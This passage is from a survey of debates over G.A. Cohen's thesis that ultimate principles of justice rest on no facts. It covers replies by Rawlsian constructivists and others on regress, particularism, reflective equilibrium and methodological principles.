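The first two premises prove less than Cohen's conclusion. Let P₀ be the principle about promises and F₀ the fact that supports it. The premises imply that there is a deeper principle, P₁, that does not rest on F₀. If P₁ rests on another fact, F₁, there is a principle P₂ that does not rest on F₁, though it may rest on some other fact. The relative claim is that for any fact that supports a principle, there is a deeper principle that does not rest on that fact. The ultimate claim is that some principle rests on no facts.

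Cohen's first two premises alone do not show that any principle is free of all facts. Each principle might rest on a fact with the help of a deeper principle, which rests on a different fact, and so on without end, just as every whole number has a larger one and none is the largest. Only the premise that the explanations end rules this out. If they do end, no fact supports the last principle, because any such support would need an explanation too and the series would continue.

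Circular explanations would also never end. In the discussion below Mandle's essay, a commenter called Pete writes that he can explain his opposition to slavery by his commitment to equality, and vice versa. Cohen's wording excludes this, because two principles cannot each be more ultimate than the other. Someone who thinks, as Pete does, that moral convictions support one another will therefore reject the second premise as Cohen states it.

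Kofman's discussion of Rawls shows how easy it is to move too quickly from the relative claim to the ultimate one. Rawls expected that, given how people and economies actually are, the difference principle would not lead to excessive inequalities. Cohen observed that nobody can call an inequality excessive without already believing that inequality is bad to some degree. Kofman agrees that this belief does not rest on the economic facts that Rawls cites. But the belief may rest on other facts, such as the fact that human beings can plan their own lives, so Cohen needs a further argument to show that a principle behind it rests on no facts at all.

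The relative claim is enough for some purposes. For example, we can ask which principle gives people's selfishness its weight in a theory of justice without deciding whether the explanations ever end.

### What the thesis leaves open

Cohen's thesis is the conditional claim that if facts support any principles, then some principles rest on no facts. Someone who thinks that facts never support principles can accept this. Cohen also meant to stay neutral on whether there are objective moral truths and on whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". His thesis is about how moral truths depend on one another or, if there are none, how a person's convictions do. Bertram at first took the article as a threat to naturalism, the view that morality is part of the natural world, but he later decided that it is a threat only in combination with further commitments, which he happened to accept.

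The thesis applies to a person's principles, correct or not, as long as she clearly grasps what they are and why she holds them. In an example from Robert Jubb that Johannsen discusses, a man believes that everyone who is evil should be killed and that everyone under six feet tall is evil, so he concludes that everyone under six feet tall should be killed. His principle about evil people explains why the supposed fact about height matters to him, but it gives nobody a good reason to accept his conclusion. Jubb objected that Cohen had shown only what logically grounds a principle, not what justifies anyone in believing it. Johannsen replies that a justification needs a principle to complete the argument, even though a complete argument is not enough to justify its conclusion.

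A person can also know that an act is wrong without knowing the deeper principle that explains why. In correspondence with Kofman, Cohen compared this to knowing that flicking a switch turns on the light without knowing anything about electricity.

Cohen did not say how people justify their ultimate principles. According to Mandle, he suggested that these principles might be self-evidently true, might need no grounds, or might not be objects of belief at all. Mandle thinks each suggestion amounts to denying that anyone can justify ultimate principles. On Cohen's view, facts cannot justify an ultimate principle, and a principle justified by a further principle would not be ultimate.

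Many philosophers would appeal here to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. In a footnote that Mandle quotes, Cohen accepts this mutual adjustment but denies that factual beliefs belong in it. Hurka had thought that Cohen's thesis leaves people free to discover principles by any method. The footnote seems more restrictive, since it concerns how people develop a moral theory, and Mandle objects to it for that reason. He thinks we are more likely to understand justice if we assume certain facts about human beings.

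### Does the series have to end?

Ypi (2012), in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, argues that Cohen's premises lead to an infinite regress. The Third Man is an objection that Plato raised to his own theory of ideas in the *Parmenides* and never answered. In that dialogue, the young Socrates holds that great things are great because they share in a single idea, greatness. Parmenides asks him to consider the great things together with greatness itself. If greatness is also great, this new group needs a further greatness to explain what its members have in common. That further greatness can then join the group, and so the ideas multiply without end.

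The regress needs three assumptions: when several things share a feature, some one thing explains why they have it; that thing also has the feature; and nothing has the feature because of itself. Ypi finds all three in Cohen. He argues that a deeper principle explains why facts support a principle. He relies on intuition to identify principles of justice, which Ypi compares to saying that justice is just. And his second premise requires the explanation to be something other than the claim it explains. Ypi thinks that if the friend may ask why a fact supports keeping promises, the friend may also ask for an explanation of the principle about happiness, and "because it is right to promote happiness" would not be an adequate answer. Cohen never limited the ban on self-explanation to facts, and Ypi thinks that doing so would have assumed what he was trying to prove.

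Johannsen replies that someone who asks for an explanation of the happiness principle could mean several things. The questioner may want to know why the woman accepts the principle. The woman can say that she has no further reason, because Cohen's premises require an explanation only when a fact supports a principle. Or the questioner may want to know why the happiness principle, together with the fact that pursuing projects makes people happy, supports helping people with their projects. Johannsen answers that the two premises make a valid argument. If the questioner wants another premise to guarantee that the argument is valid, she will need yet another to guarantee the new argument. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. To avoid it, one must accept some rules of inference without a further premise, and Cohen can do this like anyone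 else.

This reply seems to defeat the comparison with Plato, since Cohen can leave an ultimate principle unexplained without claiming that it explains itself. But Ypi also attacks his reasons for thinking that the series ends, and these attacks are harder to answer. She argues that to deny that there are infinitely many principles, Cohen must take a position on which principles there are, which would compromise his neutrality about moral truth. Johannsen's version avoids this problem by counting a person's reasons instead. He says that a finite mind has a finite number of reasons. Kofman observes that anyone who believes p is committed to infinitely many other claims, such as "p or p". But these trivial consequences are not the person's reasons for believing p, so they do not threaten Johannsen's version.

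The requirement that a person clearly grasp her reasons raises another difficulty. If grasping them means being able to finish the series, then the series ends by definition for everyone who meets the requirement, and the thesis doesn't apply to anyone else. Cohen allowed that some opponents might accept his three premises but reject this requirement. They might say that their norms took shape in actual conditions and that it makes no sense to ask what they would believe in absurd ones. Ypi answers that Cohen cannot easily allow this, because one of his arguments for the third premise depends on the requirement.

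Mandle quotes Cohen's example of such conditions. Cohen finds it bewildering to ask what principles we would affirm for beings like adult humans whose whole lives lasted twenty-four hours. If a clear grasp of one's principles includes an answer to that question, few people have a clear grasp of theirs. But it may include only knowing one's reasons for the principles one has now, and then the thesis applies to many more people. Even so, some of them may reach a point where they cannot tell whether a fact is among their reasons. For example, someone who believes in promoting happiness may never have asked whether she believes in it partly because human happiness usually lasts longer than a day.

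### Facts without principles

Particularists can deny that facts need principles in order to matter. Suppose a man is about to drop a baby. On a particularist view, this may be wrong just because it would hurt this baby, with no need for a general rule. Kofman mentions H. A. Prichard and Jonathan Dancy as philosophers for whom a judgement like "harming this baby is wrong" is a better candidate than an abstract principle for a belief that needs no support.

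Cohen can reply that his thesis is about facts that support principles, and that a judgement about one baby is not a general directive. So a particularist who holds no principles is not a counterexample. But then Cohen cannot use the thesis to show that the particularist has a fact-free principle.

A particularist who accepts rough generalizations is a harder case for Cohen. She may agree that people should not drop babies and explain this by pointing to particular babies whom it would be wrong to drop. Her explanation involves no deeper principle, so it is the kind of example Cohen had asked his opponents for. He could reply, using Hurka's distinction, that these cases are only her evidence for the generalization and that something more general explains why it is true. But a particularist will say that the wrongness of the particular acts is all that makes the generalization true. Cohen's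 premise then depends on the assumption that moral explanations are general, which particularists deny.

Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, raises a different doubt. He denies that the truth of a moral principle is part of what explains why a particular act is right or wrong. The kind of explanation he has in mind is grounding, the relation between a truth and whatever makes it true. He considers two views of what principles are. On the first, a principle is only a claim about which acts are wrong in every possible world, for instance that all pointlessly cruel acts are wrong. But one thing can necessarily accompany another without explaining it. Seven is prime whenever it rains, but rain does not explain why seven is prime. On the second, a principle is a claim about what makes acts wrong, for instance that the pointless pain of a cruel act makes it wrong. If that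 is true, the pain already makes the act wrong, and the principle adds nothing to the explanation.

Berker's argument is about acts, while Cohen's second premise is about principles, so Cohen could grant that pain alone makes the cruel act wrong and still ask why it does. But a similar argument seems to apply to the promise example. Suppose the principle about projects means that helping people with their projects makes an act obligatory. Then promise-keeping is obligatory because it helps, and the principle states this without being an additional reason.

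Gideon Rosen and David Enoch have defended the more familiar view that moral laws and ordinary facts together make an act wrong. Similarly, a driver's speed makes her driving illegal only together with the speed limit. We can see that the limit contributes because the same speed is legal on a road with a higher limit. It is harder to show that a basic moral principle contributes anything, because we can't point to a case where the principle is different and pointless cruelty is permissible.

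How seriously Berker's argument challenges Cohen's thesis depends on what the thesis is about. Hurka reads it as a claim about what makes principles true, and on that reading the challenge is serious. Johannsen reads it as a claim about which of a person's beliefs explain her other beliefs. On his reading, the woman's belief that we should help people with their projects can explain why she cares about promises, whether or not that principle helps to make promise-breaking wrong.

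### A trivial fact-free principle

Kofman mainly objects that a principle free of any given fact is too easy to produce. If fact F supports principle P, one can write "If F, then P" and believe it whether or not F is true. In the promise example, the resulting principle is that if people can pursue their projects only when others keep promises, then people should keep promises. The woman is committed to this principle, and it does not depend on whether promises really help anyone's projects. But it does not explain why the fact matters, which she had already told her friend it does. The principle that we should help people with their projects is more informative because it is more general, and it also gives us a reason to lend tools or teach someone to read.

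Kofman thinks Cohen's examples hide this difference because most of them move to a more general principle. In another case he gives, George ought to visit his mother in hospital. If so, anyone in a relevantly similar situation ought to visit their own mother too, and this principle could be true even if George did not exist. But a principle that anyone identical to George and in his situation should visit George's mother would explain nothing. A useful principle would mention how much people in close relationships can affect each other's well-being. It would still be a conditional, in which the facts about such relationships appear as hypothetical facts.

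Miller suggested avoiding triviality by requiring ultimate principles to be unconditional. Kofman answers that this would make no difference, because "Help the needy" means the same as "If someone is needy, you should help them". A bare "If F, then P" is trivial because it only repeats the original claim.

The difficulty grows once one states the exceptions. A promise may not bind someone who made it under duress or because of a deception, and a trivial promise gives way when another person urgently needs help. The full principle therefore depends on a long list of conditions, F₁ to Fₙ. To make it fact-free, one would copy the whole list after the word "if". Kofman compares Cohen to Carroll's tortoise, who keeps demanding premises that add nothing to the reasoning. Johannsen disagrees, because a fact on its own does not entail a principle, whereas the argument in Carroll's dialogue was valid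 from the start. But this answers only the charge that the extra premise is unnecessary, since a premise can be necessary for a valid argument and still be uninformative.

Pogge, a political philosopher who defends Rawls, calls a principle internally fact-sensitive if its content refers to facts, and externally fact-sensitive if it applies only when certain facts hold. Putting F into an if-clause turns external fact-sensitivity into internal fact-sensitivity. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles of the internal kind. If so, defenders of Rawls can rewrite his principles in the same way, and several have used versions of this reply.

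The strength of the second premise depends on what Cohen counts as an explanation. If a bare conditional is enough, we can easily find a fact-free principle behind any other, but it tells us little. If he requires a more general principle, there may be none left to find once someone has reached the most general principle she holds for a reason. Kofman thinks any further step would then be either a restatement or a platitude.

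However, a conditional can be informative even if nothing more general supports it. One example is the principle that if a creature can suffer, we should not hurt it needlessly. This makes suffering the important fact, rather than intelligence or species, and people who argue about how to treat animals often disagree about which of these matters. Someone who accepts the principle may have nothing more basic to support it with. Kofman could agree, since he allows that a principle has explanatory force when it picks out the relevant hypothetical facts. He would add that to defend it we still have to look closely at what creatures are like, and that calling it fact-free only draws attention away from that work.

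### Support for several basic values

Johannsen's 2016 article gives a practical reason to care about Cohen's thesis, which some critics think does not matter much even if it is true. People make rules to suit the constraints they face, and some constraints change, including a few that everyone had thought permanent. Suppose a country designs its pay scales for people who will not work hard without bonuses, and two generations later most people will work hard without them. People can then work out new rules if they know which principles the old ones served, but not if they know only the old rules.

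*On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* gives a more theoretical reason, arguing that the thesis supports pluralism, the view that there is more than one fundamental principle. Cohen was a pluralist, but he never claimed that his thesis supported pluralism.

A common worry about pluralism is that its basic principles may require incompatible acts. If equality requires one policy and welfare another, citizens who cannot adopt both seem bound to do wrong. Johannsen thinks this worry confuses fundamental principles with principles that tell people directly how to act. He borrows a formula from Pablo Gilabert and writes an action-guiding principle as "A ought to X in C", where A is a group of people, X an action and C the circumstances. A fact-insensitive principle adds "to the extent that they reasonably can". The word "can" allows for what is feasible, and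 "reasonably" for moral losses. Two principles of this longer form can favor different acts without being inconsistent, because each allows for compromise.

He illustrates this with the levelling-down objection that strict equality can require making everyone worse off. In the earlier example of two groups, equal pay left everyone with 10, while unequal pay gave the talented 20 and the rest 12. Suppose every feasible way of achieving equality involves a loss of this kind. Johannsen still keeps equality as a principle, though many philosophers would then reject it. He uses it as one premise of an argument, alongside the principle that citizens should promote the interests of those who live in their society. Together with the fact about feasibility, these principles support a rule that permits only inequalities that benefit everyone. Equality still matters because it is the reason the rule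 forbids other inequalities.

The argument removes a difficulty for pluralists, but Cohen's thesis contributes less to it than Johannsen's formula, "to the extent that they reasonably can", does. A pluralist who thought that basic principles rest on facts could add the formula to them just as easily. The formula also doesn't specify how much equality citizens should give up for how much welfare. In a passage that Kofman quotes, Cohen said that there is no method for combining such principles, and that we have to make trade-offs we cannot defend by argument. Kofman finds this too gloomy, since most people have no doubt that they may lie to a murderer to save a life.

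Johannsen's other argument depends more directly on the thesis. If a principle does not rest on facts, nobody can defend it against an imaginary counterexample by saying that the case will never arise. Cohen made this point about utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness. Some people oppose it because they fear that it might lead a government to introduce slavery. A utilitarian can try to reassure them with evidence that slavery will never maximize happiness. Others object that slavery would be wrong even if it did maximize happiness, and no evidence about its actual effects will answer them.

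Johannsen infers that happiness is not the only fundamental value. A pluralist can say that slavery that maximized happiness would be efficient but far too unfair. Someone who cares only about equality would have to approve of making everyone worse off whenever equality required it, while a pluralist can call this fair but too wasteful. Johannsen suspects that for any single principle, there is some imaginary case in which most people would reject its consequences.

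Readers can test Cohen's own egalitarianism in the same way. Cohen was a luck egalitarian: he thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. A commenter on Mandle's essay imagined people who are reborn under a strict law of karma, so that differences in talent and social position are never morally arbitrary. Luck egalitarians would seem to have no objection to inequality among them. The commenter suspected Cohen would still want these people to live as equals. If so, his view must rest on a more basic principle, which the commenter wished he had stated.

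A defender of a single principle can reply that judgements about such strange cases are unreliable. This reply has some force, since Cohen himself found the beings who live for a day bewildering. But not every imaginary case is so strange. Most people are at least as sure that slavery would be wrong even if it maximized happiness as they are of any utilitarian argument in its favour. This makes it hard to defend happiness as the only basic value, though a utilitarian who accepts that slavery would be right in that case can still do so consistently.

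## How constructivists answered Cohen, 2003 to 2020

Few of the constructivists who answered Cohen tried to refute his thesis. Most granted that some principle behind Rawls's theory may rest on no facts, and asked what harm this would do. Cohen thought it would do great harm because, according to him, constructivists believe that all sound principles rest partly on facts. If his thesis is true, that belief is false, and a procedure that draws on facts about motives and scarcity cannot yield the most basic principles of justice.

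Mandle (2003), in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, argued that Rawls never claimed that all sound principles rest on facts. Cohen's main evidence was Rawls's remark that only the conditions of life as we know it can justify a conception of justice. Mandle thinks Rawls was excluding two kinds of principle: those that work only while citizens don't know the real reasons for them, as with Plato's noble lie, and those that rely on an afterlife to make up for injustice in this life. Other principles could still rest on a deeper one that involves no facts.

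Cohen also relied on Rawls's phrase "first principles of justice". Mandle takes these to be principles that do not derive from other principles of justice, though they may derive from something else. In his later work, Rawls expected citizens to find further support for the principles in their own comprehensive doctrines (their religious or philosophical views about life as a whole). A Catholic and an atheist could then accept the same principles of justice for different ultimate reasons, and Rawls did not have to say whether those reasons depend on facts. A commenter, Thomas, replied that this suits the later Rawls better than *A Theory of Justice*, which he thought Rawls had meant as a comprehensive doctrine.

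Mandle argued that Cohen and Rawls really disagreed about the purpose of political philosophy. Cohen wanted to know what we should think about justice, even where the answer makes no practical difference, while Rawls wanted principles for designing institutions. Rawls thought that insisting on ultimate principles first could get in the way of that aim in a society with many religions.

### The unearthed Rawlsian principle

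Estlund's "unearthed" Rawlsian principle is that institutions ought to meet whatever principles the parties would choose given the facts. Mandle had said that Rawls could accept a deeper principle of this kind. Estlund calls it "unearthed" because he finds it by Cohen's method of asking why certain facts matter and looking for the principle beneath them.

The earlier example of two groups shows why this principle is fact-insensitive. If talented people would work just as hard for equal pay, the parties might choose strict equality instead of the difference principle, which would then no longer be the right principle for that society. But the unearthed principle would still hold, because it covers both cases. The same reasoning applies to scarcity, envy or any other general fact the parties use.

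Estlund treats this part of Cohen's critique as a formal objection to where Rawls's two principles stand in the order of explanation, because it leaves their content unchanged. It does not show that justice requires anything different from what Rawls said.

Estlund compares this structure to the *Euthyphro* problem because the parties' choice cannot be the source of its own authority. Suppose the parties also voted on whether institutions should follow the original position's results, and they voted yes. That vote would not persuade anyone who doubted that the parties' votes matter. Similarly, a command from God to obey God's commands would give no reason to someone who doubted that such commands bind her. In both cases the authority has to come from a principle that does not depend on what the parties choose or what God commands.

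Alex Gregory made a related point in the discussion below Mandle's 2009 essay. If people make up the principles of justice, they could make up principles that required only that we produce enormous amounts of cheese. Constructivists will think that something has gone wrong, so they must accept that some ways of making principles are better than others. If people also made up the standards for making principles well, the same question arises about those standards. Gregory concluded that either anything goes or some standards are not made up.

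Rawls may have agreed. Estlund quotes his later statement that only the substantive principles of justice are constructed, while the procedure itself is "simply laid out". On this reading, Rawls left it open whether a deeper principle explains why the procedure matters. The unearthed principle might even rest on further principles. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* points out that Cohen's thesis would show that all fundamental principles are fact-insensitive, but not that all fact-insensitive principles are fundamental.

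It is just as easy to find a rival principle. One is that institutions ought to meet whatever principles the parties would choose if they believed that talented people will work hard for equal pay. This principle does not depend on how talented people actually behave, so it is no less fact-insensitive than Estlund's. Rawls's defenders still have to explain why the parties should have the information that Rawls gives them.

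### A sequence that ends in a rule for theorizing

Ronzoni and Valentini, writing in 2008, tried to justify constructivist procedures without any moral premise. Cohen had anticipated the attempt. He imagined an opponent who ends the series of explanations with a methodological principle, one that doesn't tell people what to do but tells them how to choose the principles that do. Ronzoni and Valentini propose this sequence:

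- P1: One ought to act on the principles that constructive procedure X delivers.
- F1: Procedure X is the best way to justify principles without appealing to moral facts that exist independently.
- P2: One ought not to propose principles whose validity depends on the supposed existence of independent moral facts.
- F2: Nobody has a compelling proof that independent moral facts exist, or that they do not.
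- P3: When theorizing, one ought not to start from assumptions that go beyond what one can plausibly claim to know.

P3 and F2 together support P2, and P2 and F1 together support P1. The sequence has the form Cohen requires, because each fact supports a principle only with the help of a deeper principle, and the deepest principle, P3, rests on no facts.

Ronzoni and Valentini call P3 methodological because it concerns how to build a theory in any field. They compare it to the rule that a sound theory should not contain contradictions. When constructivists claim that all sound principles depend on facts, they surely mean principles that guide action, such as Rawls's two principles of justice, and not rules of that kind. An instruction to follow the original position would also count as methodological in a loose sense, but it could not end the sequence, because one can ask why anyone should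 follow that procedure rather than another. If P3 is the last step, P1 is the most basic principle about how to act, and it depends on facts, as constructivists had claimed.

Cohen replied that "procedure is not ultimate". Rawls had conceded that not everything in his theory is constructed, and he designed the original position to treat people as free and equal. Cohen considered it a substantive moral principle that we should regard people this way, and he did not see how that principle could rest on facts. He also thought the principle was hard to reconcile with Rawls's claim that even the most fundamental principles depend on facts.

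### From agnosticism to free and equal standing

Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the later Rawls treated freedom and equality as a moral conviction, but they think a constructivist can derive both from agnosticism about moral truth. They imagine three people who depend on one another and need common rules. A wants a hierarchy, B wants ginger-haired people to get a larger share of goods, and C wants equality. Each knows that they cannot prove the others wrong.

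If they are rational, each sets aside her own view and reasons from premises that none of them disputes. Each wants to carry out her own plans, and they all need to coordinate. The more A demands for herself, the more reason the others have to refuse. If she proposes that they let Rex decide everything, the others will ask why it should be Rex. By assumption he has no better access than anyone else to the truth about how they should live together, so A has no answer that they need to accept.

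On this account, people are free only in the sense that any moral agent must be. Equality is a constraint on the argument rather than a value to promote, because no one has the authority to leave anyone else out. Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that it is irrational, rather than intrinsically wrong, for A to impose her view on the others.

The argument depends on agnosticism about moral truths rather than the belief that there are none. Someone sure that there were none could conclude that the strongest may do as they like, but an agnostic cannot, because the people she overrules might be right. Ronzoni and Valentini compare the agnostic to a religious believer who knows that she cannot prove God's existence. The believer can reasonably keep her faith, but not impose its practical consequences on people who reasonably reject it.

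They also consider the objection that several procedures would satisfy P3, including Rawls's original position, Kant's Categorical Imperative and T. M. Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. They accept this, and they accept that the procedures will give different answers to some questions. But they think all plausible versions would exclude certain rules, such as one that let people torture others for fun or one that prohibited gay marriage, because people would never agree to these unanimously. Another critic suggested that a vote or a coin toss would also avoid any appeal to moral truth. They reply that either method would need some authority of its own, and that an agnostic can find this only in the fact that everyone could accept the method as a fair way to decide.

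The weak point is the step from what people may assume when they theorize to what they may do to one another. A meteorologist also should not assume more than she can claim to know, but nobody thinks that everyone affected by the weather has to accept her forecast. Suppose A takes most of the timber without claiming that she is entitled to it. She has hurt the others, but she has not relied on any unproven moral premise, so it is hard to see how she has broken P3. Ronzoni and Valentini would answer that she has acted without a rational justification. But they describe their agents as looking for "morally legitimate terms", and in a note they add the condition that we wish to act morally. A person who wants to justify her conduct to others already accepts something very like the substantive principle that Cohen said we would find.

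Estlund raises the same difficulty in a note on their article. He writes that Cohen would surely ask what gives this way of constructing justifications its moral significance, if not a deeper principle. F1 may also include a value judgement, since people who disagree about which procedure is best may disagree partly about what people owe each other.

Ronzoni and Valentini admit that they have not shown that constructivists can meet Cohen's challenge. They have not fully explained how a methodological principle could generate P1, only sketched the form an explanation might take. They claim only that Cohen's thesis is not enough to refute constructivism, not that constructivism is correct. To refute it, Cohen would have to show that methodological principles can never yield principles of action, whatever facts we combine them with. Or he would have to deny F2 and argue that we can plausibly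 claim to know some moral facts, which would draw him into the debate about moral truth that he wanted to avoid.

They seem to be right, because a thesis about how facts support principles does not determine what kind of principle comes last. Cohen could also reply that P3 is itself a substantive principle, but they suspect that the dispute would then be mostly about words. Andrew Forcehimes and Robert Talisse, who defended Cohen in 2013, point out that he mentioned non-normative ultimate principles only when speaking for an imagined objector. They read his thesis as covering principles about how to choose as well as how to act. If so, a sequence that ends in P3 is an instance of his thesis, and it contradicts Rawls only if Rawls meant that no principle of any kind is free of facts.

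### Facts in Rawls's case for his principles

Kurtulmus (2009), in *Rawls and Cohen on Facts and Principles*, argues that Rawls did not deny Cohen's thesis and that its truth would not damage the original position. He compares the role of facts in Rawls's justification to their role in some defences of utilitarianism, and cites R. M. Hare for the strategy behind those defences. When critics raised the case of slavery that maximizes happiness, Hare answered that slavery causes misery in the actual world, and that people formed their moral convictions for this world, not for imaginary ones.

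In such a defence, facts help to show that the utilitarian principle does not conflict with our firm convictions about actual cases, but they do not make the principle true. The facts about economies that Rawls mentions could serve the same purpose. When he expects the difference principle not to lead to excessive inequality, he would be checking its consequences against what we already believe about justice, and this check gives us more confidence in the principle.

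Rawls also refused to look for principles that hold in all possible worlds. Kurtulmus notes that Rawls's remarks are about how to conduct moral inquiry, not about the nature of moral truth. Rawls was arguing against philosophers who relied mainly on analyzing moral language. He also wrote before most philosophers knew Saul Kripke's arguments for separating what is necessarily true from what is true by virtue of meaning. This may be why he moved so quickly from criticizing conceptual analysis to dismissing possible worlds.

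Some constructivist procedures may yield principles that hold whatever the facts are. Kurtulmus mentions Onora O'Neill's argument about the Categorical Imperative, which allows people to act only on principles that everyone could adopt. If everyone became a slave, nobody would have property rights, so there would be no slaveholders and therefore no slaves. Nobody can consistently will that everyone become a slave, and on some interpretations this makes slavery wrong in every possible world.

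The comparison with utilitarianism would not have reassured Cohen, because he rejected this defence when utilitarians used it. Evidence about our economy is irrelevant to the objection that the difference principle would permit vast inequality in a different one. Rawls could reply that he was looking for principles for societies like ours. This seems reasonable, but Cohen would answer that such principles are not fundamental, and the two would then disagree only about whether that matters.

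Pogge's *Cohen to the Rescue* clarifies the dispute by distinguishing facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for it to apply at all. Suppose a Norwegian tenants' association believes that landlords must heat their flats. If the principle is "heat the flats" and applies only in countries with cold winters, it is externally fact-sensitive. The association could instead adopt the principle that landlords must heat their flats wherever winters are cold, which is internally fact-sensitive. This second principle applies in Kenya as well as in Norway, but landlords in Mombasa can satisfy it without heating their flats because winters there are warm.

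The unearthed Rawlsian principle is of the internal kind, which Pogge expected Cohen to accept, since it refers to the facts the parties know, including facts about selfishness and scarcity.

Pogge also asks whether Cohen's arguments cover all the rivals of his Platonism. Cohen agreed with Plato that justice is the same at all times and in all places, whatever the world is like. But in a passage that Estlund quotes, he denied that this was part of his claim that justice ultimately rests on no facts. A constructivist can therefore accept that claim without believing in anything like a Platonic form of justice.

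### Explaining a principle and justifying belief in it

Robert Jubb argued in 2009 that Cohen could use his thesis against Rawls only by confusing what logically grounds a principle with what justifies belief in it. Jubb grants that, as a matter of logic, a fact supports a principle only in virtue of another principle. But contractualists, who derive principles from a hypothetical agreement, need only point to some plausible principle that completes the logic. Jubb argues that they can, and that Cohen's thesis therefore does not threaten them. He also separates the thesis from Cohen's claim that justice is not a matter of regulation, since someone could accept either without the other.

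Forcehimes and Talisse reply that Cohen's claim was about explanation, and that he never said ultimate principles are enough to justify anything. He stayed neutral on whether every principle needs a justification. The fact that people can have complete but terrible arguments is therefore no objection to his claim.

Forcehimes and Talisse also think that critics such as Jubb risk undermining their own arguments. They compare these critics to someone who argues against modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A, then B" and A. Suppose this person argues that if nobody can justify the rule without using it, then it is invalid, and that nobody can justify it without using it, so it is invalid. That argument uses the rule it rejects. Similarly, a critic who offers a counterexample to Cohen, but relies on a further principle to explain why a fact matters in it, uses the structure he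 means to reject. Forcehimes and Talisse conclude only that these particular objections are unlikely to succeed, not that Cohen was right.

Jubb could accept most of this reply. If Cohen's thesis is only about explanation, it survives Jubb's objection but gives little reason to doubt that the original position can justify principles of justice. Rob, a commenter on Mandle's 2009 essay, asked whether the original position was supposed to explain the principles or justify them. The later Rawls wanted to avoid deep metaphysical claims, so he would presumably have said that it justifies his principles, not that it makes them true.

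In the same discussion, Mandle and Hurka debated whether these are two separate tasks. After Hurka compared moral principles to the law of gravity, Bertram distinguished what justifies someone's belief in a principle from what makes the principle true. His example was that he might believe a principle because Mandle, a reliable expert, told him about it, but that this would not make it true.

Mandle agreed that testimony doesn't explain why a principle is true. But he thought that experts are reliable only if they respond to the right reasons, and that those reasons both justify the principle and explain it. He added that Hurka's comparison fails in one respect, because we can ask what explains a ball's fall but it makes no sense to ask what justifies it. We can justify a principle itself, and Mandle could not see what was left to explain once someone had done so.

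Mandle is right about the ball, but his argument does not cover every reason for believing a principle. Most people are sure that it is wrong to beat a dog for fun. This conviction supports the principle that we should not cause needless pain, because the principle fits it. But what people think about dogs does not seem to make the principle true. Hurka gives the example of Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who thought that we know basic moral principles by intuition, but who also defended his own by arguing that they fit common-sense morality.

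Some constructivists will reject Hurka's answer. If people make principles of justice instead of discovering them, as Bertram supposed followers of Rawls would say, then the fit between a principle and our convictions may be part of what makes the principle valid. Any facts used to reach that fit would then be more than evidence for the principle. So Hurka's distinction protects Cohen's thesis only if we already think that something other than our reasoning makes moral principles true.

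### Reflective equilibrium and the place of facts in it

Dumitru's survey *How should we justify moral principles?* (2020), which defends constructivism, describes the steps of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of fitting judgements and principles together. A person begins with her considered judgements, those she makes in conditions that favour a sense of justice. She discards judgements that are probably mistaken or that owe too much to her own interests. She then compares several sets of principles with the remaining judgements, using background theories to help her choose. When these conflict, she may revise a judgement, a principle or a background theory, and no judgement is permanently safe from revision.

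Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person finds the principles that fit her existing judgements with the fewest changes. In the wide version, she also considers rival conceptions of justice and the arguments for them, and her views may change a great deal.

Factual beliefs enter mainly through the background theories. Dumitru gives the example of a person who wants to know what we owe future generations. This person first discards the belief that only her own descendants deserve resources. She then compares the principle that everyone should have equal shares with the principle that everyone should have enough. Dumitru writes that if the person learns that people despise equal distributions, she might have to give up the egalitarian principle.

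Cohen would have objected to that last step, because he excluded factual beliefs from the method in a footnote. That people despise equality may be a reason not to legislate for it, but for Cohen it is not evidence against equality being just. Bertram guessed that Cohen could still let people use facts to find true principles, as long as the facts did not help make those principles true. Rob thought the footnote showed the opposite, and that Cohen had applied a claim about explanation to a question about how we should form our beliefs.

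If Cohen meant the footnote literally, he asked for too much, because even the first step of the method depends on facts. A man may feel certain that immigrants deserve less than he does. If he learns that this conviction came from years of propaganda, or that it protects his job, he has reason to trust it less. Without such factual beliefs, he could not tell his considered judgements from his other judgements.

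Cohen could have allowed this and still excluded the fact that people despise equality. The discovery about propaganda bears on whether the man's judgement is reliable. Dumitru's person would need a further argument to show that other people's dislike of equality is evidence about what is just. Cohen could also let people suppose things without believing them. They could ask, for example, whether slavery would be unjust if it made everyone happier. A more moderate version of his restriction would therefore allow facts about how reliable our judgements are and imagined facts that help to test a principle. It would exclude actual facts about what people want or will tolerate, unless someone could explain why they are evidence about justice.

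Rawls also used reflective equilibrium to defend the original position. He thought its conditions were reasonable partly because we already accept them or could come to accept them on reflection, and because the resulting principles match our considered judgements. This answers Cohen's remark that procedure is not ultimate, though in a different way from P3. Many judgements support the procedure, and it supports them in turn. Dumitru objects that Cohen presupposes foundationalism, the view that some beliefs support the rest without needing support from them. Cohen's thesis does require this kind of order among explanations but, as Hurka pointed out, not among our reasons for belief.

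A person can also reach equilibrium with terrible judgements. Sem de Maagt, a philosopher sympathetic to Kantian constructivism, asks whether coherent homophobia is any better justified than incoherent homophobia. Dumitru reports the usual answer, that critical reflection or an encounter with other moral theories would remove such views. This may be optimistic, since a homophobe can meet many arguments and reject them all. Facts would help with some homophobes, such as those who object to gay parents only because they think the children suffer, but not with those whose objection does not depend on harm.

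### A supreme principle behind the principles of justice

In his own reply to Cohen, which Dumitru summarizes, De Maagt concedes more than Ronzoni and Valentini do. He agrees that the foundation of morality cannot be empirical, but he distinguishes the supreme principle of morality from the fundamental principles of justice. For Rawls, the supreme principle is respect for persons as free and equal, which rests on no facts. The fundamental principles of justice rest on both that principle and facts about people and their circumstances. Kant's theory has the same structure, since he grounded the Categorical Imperative in reason alone but used facts about human dependence and vulnerability to work out what morality requires.

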